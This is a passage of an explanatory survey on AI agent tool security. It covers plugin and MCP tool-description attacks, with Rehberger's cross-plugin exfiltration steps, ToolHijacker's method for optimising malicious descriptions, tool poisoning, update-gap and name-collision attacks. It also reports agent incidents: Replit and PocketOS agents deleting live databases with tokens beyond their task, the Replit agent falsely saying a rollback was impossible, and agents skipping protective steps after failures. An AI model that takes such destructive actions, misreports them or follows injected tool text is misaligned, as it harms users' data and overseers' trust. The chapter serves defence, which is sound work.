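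Few MCP projects include such limits. The researchers read 95 public server and transport repositories in full and found that 17 had any relevant safeguard and only one limited cost. But they argue that the responsibility belongs to the application that runs the agent, so a server's users may have limits even if its code has none.

### When the log names only the user

Investigators usually start with the logs after an attack, but if an agent used an employee's token, a mail service may have recorded the agent's actions as the employee's. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent worked through the user's account, so the proposed change that leaked the data would appear to come from the user.

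The runtime can supply information that the service lacks. The table shows what investigators could learn from each if the office assistant had used an employee's token to send the customer list to an attacker.

| Question | Mail service's log | A good runtime log |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account sent the email? | The employee's | The employee's, through the assistant |
| What had she asked for? | Unknown | A check for an unpaid invoice and a reply |
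| What had the model read before the call? | Unknown | Two emails and the customer records |
| Did anyone approve the call? | Unknown | No |

Investigators can use such a log to find the hostile email and show that the employee never asked for the records to be sent, though the log doesn't prove which text caused the call. It also contains copies of private messages, so it needs protection too, and the agent must not be able to edit it. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider it critical for companies whose runtime manages many users' accounts to record every use of a credential.

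### Tokens and agent identity in 2026

OAuth is now the standard way to connect agents to private data through MCP. Microsoft still accepts API keys for ordinary API plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not for MCP servers. ChatGPT has plugins again, but they are now packages of instructions and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's *Authentication* explains what the MCP authorisation specification requires of a server that ChatGPT connects to. The server must check the token on every request and reject it if it has expired, lacks the necessary scope or comes from the wrong issuer. It must also reject tokens meant for a different server, so a malicious server that receives a user's token can't use it elsewhere.

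The sign-in process has also become stricter. ChatGPT creates a new secret for each sign-in and must prove it has this secret when it exchanges the code for a token, so an intercepted code is useless by itself. This technique, called PKCE, would not have been enough to stop the Kesem AI attack, because the attacker wrote the sign-in link and could also have started the sign-in process. Checking the exact return address would have stopped it, and OpenAI tells developers to copy that address into their list of permitted ones.

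A server can now also identify the software behind a request. ChatGPT presents a certificate that proves the connection comes from OpenAI, while the OAuth token identifies the user. The server can therefore log both ChatGPT and the employee it acted for. But the certificate is the same whether the employee or a hostile document prompted the call. ChatGPT also doesn't support service accounts, which would give an agent an identity separate from any user's.

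Users can connect several accounts to one plugin, such as a personal and a work account, and the model chooses which to use for each call. Tymshare's engineers had let the compiler choose between two authorities using fixed code. Because the model instead chooses based on its context, hostile text might lead it to use the work account for a personal task. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes central controls that let a company's administrators decide which apps employees can connect.

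Official guidance is more general. According to Zhu and Wang, the security organisation OWASP recommends least privilege, human approval for high-risk actions and separating outside content from instructions. The US standards agency NIST recommends monitoring systems while they are in use and assessing the tools and APIs built into them. Zhu and Wang also note that the June 2025 version of the MCP specification has no standard check on whether a call's effect matches what the user asked for.

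## Risks from third-party tools and their descriptions

Suppose the company adds an outside developer's calendar tool so that the office assistant can offer customers appointments. The developer writes the tool's name and description, and both are in the model's context at the start of every task. An attacker who writes a tool description therefore doesn't have to wait for the assistant to open a hostile email.

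### What a plugin manifest contained

ChatGPT's plugins were the first large-scale example of third-party tools for a language model. Each plugin had a manifest that described it to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, includes a sample manifest for a to-do list plugin.

| Field | Content in the sample | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `name_for_human` | TODO Manager | The user |
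| `name_for_model` | todo_manager | The model |
| `description_for_human` | Manages your TODOs! | The user |
| `description_for_model` | An app for managing a user's TODOs | The model |
| `api` | Address of a file that lists the possible requests | The runtime and the model |
| `auth` | None | The runtime |

The two descriptions match here, but the format did not require them to. A user could install a plugin after reading one description while the model followed a different one.

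*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how ChatGPT selected and called plugins. When the user switched a plugin on, ChatGPT put the plugin's description for the model and the list of possible requests into the context. The model used the description to decide whether a question called for the plugin, a one-line summary to choose the request, and further descriptions to fill in each argument. All these choices depended on ordinary English written by the plugin's developer.

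Before OpenAI launched plugins, its testers found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. OpenAI released plugins gradually for this reason and reviewed them before listing them in its store.

### What researchers found in the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues set out to list every attack that plugins, users and platforms could carry out against one another. They started with attacks known from phones, websites and smart-home devices, kept those that applied, and added new ones that arise from the use of natural language. To check the list against real plugins, they downloaded the manifests and request lists of 268 plugins on June 6, 2023, read them by hand, and installed any plugin that looked capable of a listed attack. They revised the list several times based on what they found.

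The table shows the most common goals, plus the rare but serious case of a hijacked machine.

| Between | Attacker's goal | Plugins capable of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or private key to the user's server |
| Plugin and user | Take over an account | 27 | Two plugins called Upskillr had the same code but different hosts |
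| Plugin and user | Collect user data | 35 | PDF Exporter received a whole conversation, login details included |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 | A travel plugin could show only its most profitable flights (hypothetical) |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the session | 6 | AMZPRO changed the language of ChatGPT's answers |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture another plugin's requests | 12 | Lexi Shopper received requests because its description mentioned Amazon |
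| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia claimed every travel question |

These counts don't measure malicious intent. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive the conversation to turn it into a PDF. The researchers mounted no attacks, and they point out that a bug or a careless description can create the same vulnerability.

A plugin's description can change how ChatGPT behaves even when the plugin is never called. AMZPRO, a plugin that helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction to reply in English in its own description. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO switched on, it answered an Urdu question in English and kept using English for the rest of the session, without ever calling the plugin. This instruction was harmless, but a harmful one could have affected the session in the same way.

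Expedia, a well-known company, used its plugin's description to win business from its rivals. The description told the model to use the plugin for "ANY user's travel-related queries". When the researchers installed it alongside plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel, ChatGPT sent the questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred.

The list also treats the platform as a possible attacker that could copy a plugin's data or divert its customers. In a related failure, probably an accident, ChatGPT returned the same products for two shopping plugins when asked for shoes from both. One of the shops sells beauty products, so ChatGPT very likely made up that shop's results.

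OpenAI thanked the researchers but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

### How one plugin could set off another

Two plugins could be dangerous together even if neither was malicious. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that when a user opened a web page through a browsing plugin, text on the page could make ChatGPT start the Expedia plugin and search for flights. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reports a similar result from its own test, though the user would still have had to choose and book the flight.

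Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more power and chose Zapier, which could read a user's email and files through OAuth. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, his account of the attack, gives the sequence:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with the WebPilot plugin.
2. WebPilot returns the page, including the attacker's instructions.
3. ChatGPT calls Zapier to fetch the user's latest email and summarises it in 20 words.
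4. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
5. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address, and the server records the summary.

Willison (2023) called Rehberger's attack the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaking through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger named it *cross-plugin request forgery*, after the older cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. ChatGPT acted as a confused deputy by using its mailbox access on behalf of a web page.

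Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm an action while logged in to Zapier. Without the login, a confirmation link in the chat would have been useless, because the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it.

In June 2023, OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4*. Using only trusted tools would not have helped in Rehberger's case, because WebPilot and Zapier did what they were built to do. OpenAI also announced that the store would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation.

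Rehberger doubted that anyone enforced this rule. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. He tried a few and found more with the same weakness. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a web page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that OpenAI removed the plugin only after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue unprompted. The story spread to a programmers' forum, and the plugin was gone a few hours later. Other plugins remained vulnerable. A rule that requires confirmation for actions may also miss the email theft, because in that attack one plugin only read a message and the other only opened a page.

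### Descriptions written to win the choice

Expedia's developers had guessed at wording that would make the model prefer their plugin. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, a systematic procedure for finding such wording.

In an agent with thousands of tools, a retriever first shortlists the tools whose descriptions are closest to the request, and the model then picks one. In the ToolHijacker tests, the shortlist usually had five tools. A malicious description has to pass both stages, so the ToolHijacker attack builds it in two parts. One part resembles the requests that users are likely to make, which gets the tool onto the shortlist. The other gets the model to choose the tool.

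The attacker doesn't need access to the agent under attack. The researchers built a substitute with its own model *E*, a library of made-up tools *D* and a handful of made-up requests *q*₁ to *q*ₘ. They then looked for the description *d* that maximises

(1/*m*) · Σᵢ 1[ *E*(*q*ᵢ, Top-*k*(*q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ {*d*})) = *d* ]

Top-*k* is the shortlist that the retriever draws from the library after *d* has been added. The bracket equals 1 if the model picks *d* from that shortlist and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of requests for which the model picks the malicious tool. If it picks that tool for four of five requests, the description scores 0.8. In the simpler of two versions, a language model writes the retrieval part from the made-up requests. It then proposes variants of the persuasive part, keeps the ten best, and repeats until one variant is picked for every request or the maximum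 number of rounds is reached.

Shi and colleagues tested the results on eight models from 2023 and 2024, with seven tasks per library and 100 wordings of each task. They added one malicious entry to each library.

| Target model | Library of 199 tools | Library of 9,650 tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.43% | 85.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.43% | 92.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.43% | 79.57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.14% | 77.57% |

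A plain command to pick the malicious tool made GPT-4o choose it only 4.14% of the time with the small library and 27.43% with the large one. The researchers attribute the low success rates of such handwritten attacks to the retriever, which rarely shortlists text that has little to do with the request. For one task, they also tested each half of the tool's description alone.

| Description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen by GPT-4o |
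|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Persuasive part only | 65% | 63% |
| Both | 100% | 99% |

When several genuine tools do the same job, a relevant description gets a tool considered but seldom chosen. Once the model sees the description, the persuasive half accounts for nearly all of its effect on the model's choice.

When a model chooses a tool, the tool's developer receives the user's request and controls the answer. This is not harmful in itself, but it is all a developer needs to benefit when tools compete for payments or bookings.

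### Descriptions that reach other tools

A malicious tool can also get itself called before or after another tool, rather than in place of it. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) gives the example of a LangChain tool that fetches financial news and needs a company's stock-market symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. If another tool is described as converting company names into symbols, the agent calls that one first, even when the model already knows the symbol. An agent also tends to call a tool described as checking database queries before running a query, and one described as explaining error messages after a failure.

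Once the added tool has a place in the sequence, it can harvest data by requesting more than it needs. For example, a tool that checks addresses might request the user's current location "for validation", and the agent supplies the location if it is in the context. The added tool can also corrupt data that passes through it. In one demonstration, a tool described as validating financial figures raised every share price by 10%.

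The researchers automated the attack to see how many existing tools it could affect. For each target, their program wrote one malicious tool to run before it and one to run after, then gave an agent five suitable requests. If the agent called a malicious tool in fewer than three of the five, the program rewrote that tool's description, up to three times.

The sample was 66 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections. The attack inserted a malicious tool next to at least 75% of them. Of those, 72% then leaked data and 68% could be given false data or made to return it, which is a little over half of the whole sample in each case. The 75% are ordinary tools that become exposed when someone adds a malicious one to the same agent, and most had little protection against this.

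*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested *tool poisoning*, in which the attacker's tool, unlike those in the cases above, does damage without being called. Its description contains a false rule about another tool that the user trusts, and the model follows that rule when it uses the trusted tool. In the office assistant, the description of the new calendar tool might claim that all outgoing email has to pass through a certain address for security reasons. When the employee asks for a reply to customer 4417, the company's own email tool would send it to the attacker, and a log of tool calls would show no use of the calendar tool.

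Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,348 test cases using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case adds one poisoned description to a server's genuine ones and pairs it with a harmless request. They ran the cases on 20 model settings and recorded which tool calls the model wrote.

| What the poisoned description does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changes an argument of another tool's call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
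| Diverts the model to another tool when the user asks for what the poisoned tool offers | 36.7% |
| Adds a harmful call to a related task, such as reading a private key before any file is created | 26.7% |

Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call worked best, perhaps because the call still looks like what the user asked for. The average success rate across all settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 34.3% of the attacks. Reasoning raised the success rate in the one model family where the researchers could switch it on and off, because a model that works through its tools' requirements more carefully also takes more care to meet the false ones. The rate for Qwen3-32B rose from 23.7% without reasoning to 58.5% with it.

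Models rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. The request was innocent and the tool legitimate, so a model trained to refuse harmful content had little to recognise as harmful. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the description, but in 18.9% of the failures it called the poisoned tool. The benchmark doesn't count these calls as successful attacks, though with a real malicious tool they might well have been.

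These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study also found that an attack that works in one part of the context may not work in another. InjecAgent's attack texts were written for tool results, and when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions, the success rate for the smallest Qwen3 model was 0.1% or less. A tool result is the newest text in the context, so the model notices a bare command there. Because a description is one entry in a long list, an attack there must state when the model should act and give a plausible-sounding reason.

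### What an approval covers

Users and companies normally approve a tool once, when they install it, so their approval may not cover the code that runs a month later. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this the *tool update gap* in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. In the attack they describe, the attacker publishes a useful tool, waits for people to install it, and then releases an update with the same name, description and arguments. The new version still works but also reads a credential, calls an outside service or alters a file.

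In tests of seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the hidden operation succeeded in 97.6% of runs, and the agent finished the user's task correctly in 95.9%. The hidden operation succeeds so often because the tool already has permission to run, so nobody has to persuade the model of anything. More importantly, all seven frameworks let the changed code keep the permission the user had given to the old version. Some asked the user to confirm each call, but users who confirm a call cannot tell that the program behind it has changed.

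A better model would not help against this attack, because the malicious part never enters the model's context. A tool's description can also change after approval, and an agent that reads the new description at its next start may follow instructions that nobody reviewed.

An approval can also end up with the wrong tool. MCP requires each server to give its tools different names, but two servers may use the same name, and the protocol doesn't require proof of who provides a tool. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected five models to a legitimate server and an attacker's server at once. The legitimate tool fetched and stored datasets. The attacker's tool varied in three ways:

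- its name was the same or unrelated
- its description was copied, unrelated, or reworded to sound more official
- its arguments did or did not fit the task

This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. The models mostly chose correctly when the attacker's tool had little in common with the real one. They failed most often when the name, description and arguments all matched. An official-sounding description with suitable arguments could also mislead them, even when the name was different. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called the attacker's tool in such cases. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which provider to use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes called the tool and sometimes asked.

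Asking is safer, but it doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker copies all three features, the two entries look identical to the model, and even a more capable model could pick the right one only by luck. The runtime can identify which server each tool came from, so it would have to enforce the user's choice of provider, or at least show the user a provider whose identity it has checked.

### Skills that are safe until an agent combines them

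By 2026, many agents also loaded *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and procedures for a type of task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the real skills examined. Rejecting all of those skills would not prevent the problem the paper itself studies, in which every skill passes review but using them together causes harm.

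Suppose the office assistant has one skill that lists inactive customers and another that deletes the records it is given. Each does a reasonable job. If an employee asks for a tidy database, the agent may pass the whole list from one to the other, although nobody decided that inactive customers should be deleted. The researchers write the risk of such a path as

*r* = *a* · *q*

where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path at all and *q* the probability that the path then ends in harm. If the assistant combines the two skills in 30% of such requests and half of those runs delete records that the company needs, the risk is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Reviewing each skill separately reveals neither number.

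Their benchmark runs skills separately and in combination in a simulated environment, and counts harm only if something in that environment changes.

| How one skill's output misleads the next step | Separately | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies the target for a harmful action | Near zero | 33.6% harmful |
| It vouches for something risky, such as an installation | Not comparable | Above 96.5% harmful on four of five models |
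| Its advice passes for permission | 15.7% risky approvals | 27.0% risky approvals |

The middle row is the most worrying because the skill used to justify the installation is supposed to be a security check. An agent that treats "no problems found" as a reason to go ahead gives that skill more authority than its developer intended. Similarly, an audit note that a request "appears documented" describes only the paperwork, but a later step can treat it as approval.

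### Which checks carry over from app stores

Iqbal and colleagues recommended that AI platforms borrow from phone makers and package registries, which have dealt with untrusted developers for years. Some of the borrowed checks work well on a tool's code but do much less about its description.

| Check | What it does for apps or packages | What it does for an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | Ties a name to the developer who owns it | Would prevent most name confusion, if the runtime enforced it |
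| Review of every update | Stops a new version before users get it | Works only if the platform hosts the code or can tell that it changed |
| Code scanning | Finds known malicious patterns | Still useful, but disguised code gets past it and a poisoned description contains no code |
| Permissions | Limit what an app can reach | Limit the tool's own program, but not the other tools that its description can misuse |
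| Isolation | Keeps apps away from each other's data | Separates programs, while their descriptions still share one context |

OpenAI's policy was to remove ChatGPT plugins that changed, but the plugins ran on their developers' servers, so OpenAI could see only their manifests and replies, not their code. Hosting the code, as Iqbal and colleagues suggested, would have let OpenAI see changes to it, but would also have made OpenAI responsible for running hundreds of services. Comparing a file with the approved version is easier and does show whether it has changed. As Kan and colleagues note, however, the comparison can't show whether the change is a repair or an attack, and a company that blocks all updates also blocks security fixes.

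Moving from phone apps to agents weakens isolation more than any other protection. One phone app's store listing has no effect on how another app behaves, but in an agent, AMZPRO's description changed every answer, and the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox worked through other people's tools. A platform could give each tool a separate context and pass only selected data between them. But users want an agent to copy flight details from one tool into another tool's calendar, and every such transfer is an exception to the isolation.

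Malicious descriptions are hard to catch by review because they are written in ordinary English and are often no longer than honest ones. One common filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, which exposes the strings of odd characters that some attacks produce. When set to flag fewer than 1% of honest descriptions, it missed 85.71% of the malicious ones written by a language model in the ToolHijacker attack. A ban on commanding language wouldn't work much better. Li and colleagues found phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in the descriptions of popular, harmless tools, and a strict reviewer would have had to reject Expedia's tool. Whether an instruction in a description is fair depends on whether it concerns only the tool's own use, and reviewers can disagree about that when a tool claims to check another tool's input.

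### Popularity as a sign of trust

One index lists more than 177,000 MCP tools, according to Kan and colleagues, and few companies can inspect even the ones they use. With so many tools to choose from, people and programs rely on popularity, as HuggingGPT did when it ranked models by downloads. A widely used tool has had more chances for someone to notice a fault, so popularity is some evidence that the versions people have already run are safe.

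A tool's good reputation is weak evidence about its next version, and it makes the tool more valuable to an attacker. Kan and colleagues point to two cases from ordinary software. One maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library used throughout Linux, spent about two years earning trust within the project before adding a backdoor. In the other case, an attacker took over as maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package whose reputation came from someone else's work, and then released code that stole cryptocurrency from selected users.

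## Damage with no attacker, and undoing it

The office assistant can send the customer list to a stranger by putting the wrong address in one call, even with no hostile text in its context. Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this, because the request came from the right person and the agent made a mistake carrying it out.

### Wrong recipients, vague requests and repeated payments

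In the running example of *GoEx*, Patil and colleagues' 2024 design for a safer runtime, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. In an ordinary mail program, the user would see the recipient and the text before clicking "Send", but that check disappears when a model sends the email.

A vague request can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose two customers called Jansen have open orders and an employee asks the office assistant to cancel Jansen's order. Cancelling either order is a valid call that returns a normal confirmation, so no one can tell from the result if the assistant picked the wrong one.

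Repeated payments can happen when an assistant retries a request that succeeded but was reported as failed. Suppose the assistant asks a payment service to refund a customer €180. The service makes the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The runtime reports an error, the assistant tries again, and the customer receives €360. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message from a web service doesn't prove that the action failed.

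The usual remedy is to give each intended payment its own identifier and send the same identifier with every retry. A service that has already handled that payment returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This works only if the service keeps a record of identifiers, which the company running the agent can't add from outside. It also fails if the model responds to the error by writing a new call and the runtime gives that call a new identifier. The automatic retries that some n8n workflows use are safe for a look-up but not for a refund. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes the same duplication when an agent restarts and replays steps it had already completed.

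### Workarounds after a failed step

Besides repeating failed steps, agents look for other ways to finish the task, and these may leave out a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks. Each task required a protective step first: backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. The researchers ran the tasks normally, with random failures, and with failures aimed at the protective step. They judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by the agent's own report.

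| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Sensitive action without the required protection | Protection dropped after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random failures | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Failures in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Of the 50 runs in which an agent dropped the protection after a failure, 39 still completed the task. A company that checks only whether the task was completed would have missed those 39. When failures targeted the protective step, agents dropped it most often in database tasks (22.2%), followed by uploads (17.9%) and file changes (9.5%).

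Ma and colleagues present this as an attack in which someone deliberately causes the failure, for instance by using up a request quota that several applications share. But services also fail on their own. Even when nothing failed (the first row of the table), the agent skipped the protection or carried it out inadequately in a third of runs. The models differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini omitted it from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

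A clear error message didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with four models, agents went ahead without protection in 68 runs even after a verification tool returned a genuine negative result. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

The researchers then put a gate in front of every sensitive action, and the runtime blocked any upload without a valid scan, whichever tool the agent chose. All 97 losses of protection in this third experiment occurred in runs without the gate. But when the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that just blocked actions, compared with 21 of 33 when the gate also listed the remaining permitted alternatives.

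### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin used it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

According to SaaStr, the main cause was that the preview version and the live application shared a database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. When the agent's queries returned empty results, it responded with destructive commands, which ran on the real data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so no part of Replit's software enforced it.

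The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In an 18 July post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, and its answer nearly prevented the recovery. The people in charge therefore need to know how to restore their data without relying on the agent's advice.

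Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Of these changes, separate databases address the cause most directly, because an agent confined to the development copy can't delete live records, whatever commands it writes. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

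### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its founder Jer Crane had an agent working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what followed:

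1. The agent met a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which contained the live database.
4. Railway's API deleted the volume at once, along with the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

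The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Railway agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required. A token limited to the staging environment should have made step 3 fail.

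They also agree that the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, Tom's Hardware reported, and deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so this delay would have prevented nearly all of the harm.

Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane published this as a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* cautions that a model can write a convincing explanation with no causal connection to what happened. ServiceNow has a commercial interest because it sells software for controlling agents,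 but the caution is sound. The request to Railway is better evidence of what happened than the agent's explanation.

Neither case shows how common such accidents are. Crane lists several earlier deletions involving Cursor, but these come largely from user reports and each needs checking. Agents can also go beyond their task in the companies' own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It found these cases among more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026).

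### Testing with imitation tools

ToolEmu, published in 2023, tests agents for such behaviour without risking a live database by replacing the tools with a language model. The agent writes its calls as usual, and the second model writes back results that the real tools might have returned. *POLAR* (2026), a design for rejecting calls that can't be reversed, describes ToolEmu as a sandbox for use before deployment.

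To test for the double refund, a tester could have the imitation payment service report a lost connection, then watch whether the agent looks for the first refund before it sends a second. No money moves, and the tester doesn't have to wait for a real connection to drop at the right moment. Nobody has to program an imitation bank or door lock either, because the model can start from a written description of the tool.

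The results depend on how faithfully the model imitates the tool. If an emulator had learned about Railway from a description of its website, it might have answered the deletion request with a notice that the volume would disappear in 48 hours. The agent's mistake would have looked recoverable, although the real API destroyed the data immediately. An emulator may also contradict itself during a long task, for instance by reporting no unpaid invoices and later returning one. The agent might then fail because of the contradiction, so a person has to judge whether each failure could occur with the real tool.

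AgentDojo's simulated office and bank avoid the second problem because ordinary code tracks their state, but somebody has to write that code for every tool. Failures found with an emulator are best treated as warnings to investigate. A test without failures is weak evidence that the real service is free of faults the emulator didn't reproduce.

### Checking the result instead of the plan

Most developers who worry about such accidents have a person approve each action first. Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result than before it runs. An employee may not understand a database command that changes 40 records, but can see afterward that the wrong customers are marked inactive.

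Recovering from a bad result requires a runtime that can undo it. GoEx (Gorilla Execution Engine) offers *undo* for actions that can be reversed and *damage confinement*, a limit on the worst outcome, for those that can't. Patil and colleagues built a version from existing software but did not measure how often its undo succeeds.

For a call to a web service, GoEx looks in a table for the call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, the model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee and describe their aim as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistaken payment or deletion may be unacceptable. A tool's name isn't always enough to identify its reverse. For example, if the tool for deleting Slack messages takes the number of messages as an argument, a wrong number removes other people's messages as well. Developers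 who need certainty can fill in the table themselves and allow only calls with a tested reverse.

Later systems had the same weakness. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to find both the call that undoes an action and the arguments for that call, since the model may invent either.

### A database write

GoEx can undo a database write in two ways. The model can write a second command that reverses the original one, or the runtime can use a *transaction*, a standard database feature that holds a group of changes as provisional. With a transaction, the user then either *commits* the changes, which makes them permanent, or rolls back to the previous state.

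Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to mark every customer without a recent order as inactive, then realises this was a mistake. The model's reverse command sets the same customers back to active.

| Customer | Before | After the write | After the model's reverse command | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| 4420 | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
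| 4432 | On hold | Inactive | Active | On hold |

The reverse command can't restore customer 4432 because the first write erased the account's on-hold status. The rollback restores it correctly because the database kept the old values.

GoEx tests reverse commands before relying on them. Copying a whole database would take a lot of resources, so the model creates a tiny one in a container, and the runtime checks there that the reverse command undoes the original. But if the model's test database contains only active customers, the faulty command passes. The same model writes the command and the test, so both can omit the same case.

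Transactions have a drawback too, because other users may have to wait while one user's changes await a decision. Reverse commands avoid this delay but can overwrite newer work. If a colleague changes customer 4420's status before the undo, the reverse command replaces the colleague's entry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises this difficulty for several agents working at once, since undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

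For files, GoEx offers the same choice and saves earlier versions with Git, a version-control program. Git tracks only files inside the folder where it is set up, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

### All or nothing

Making every action undoable would require storing many versions of the system. Patil and colleagues propose grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points. A user could also require *atomicity*, which means that either all the actions in a task succeed or the runtime restores the state from before the first action.

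Rolling back a transaction works well inside one database. A task that crosses several services is harder to undo, because no shared transaction covers a database, a bank and a mail server. In 1987, database researchers proposed a partial solution called the *saga*, which splits a long job into small transactions and gives each a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that a compensating action is a new operation that needs permission and can fail. Even a successful refund doesn't undo a rent payment that bounced because the customer's money was missing for three days.

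A runtime can avoid some of these problems by delaying actions it can't undo. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) keeps changes to local data reversible and holds outgoing effects until the runtime has checked the whole task. If the office assistant's invoice look-up fails in such a system, the runtime hasn't yet sent the assistant's reply to the customer. But the agent can't get an answer to a message that hasn't been sent, so when a task involves a conversation with someone outside, the runtime has to release messages at several points during the task.

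Few systems for long-running agents can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

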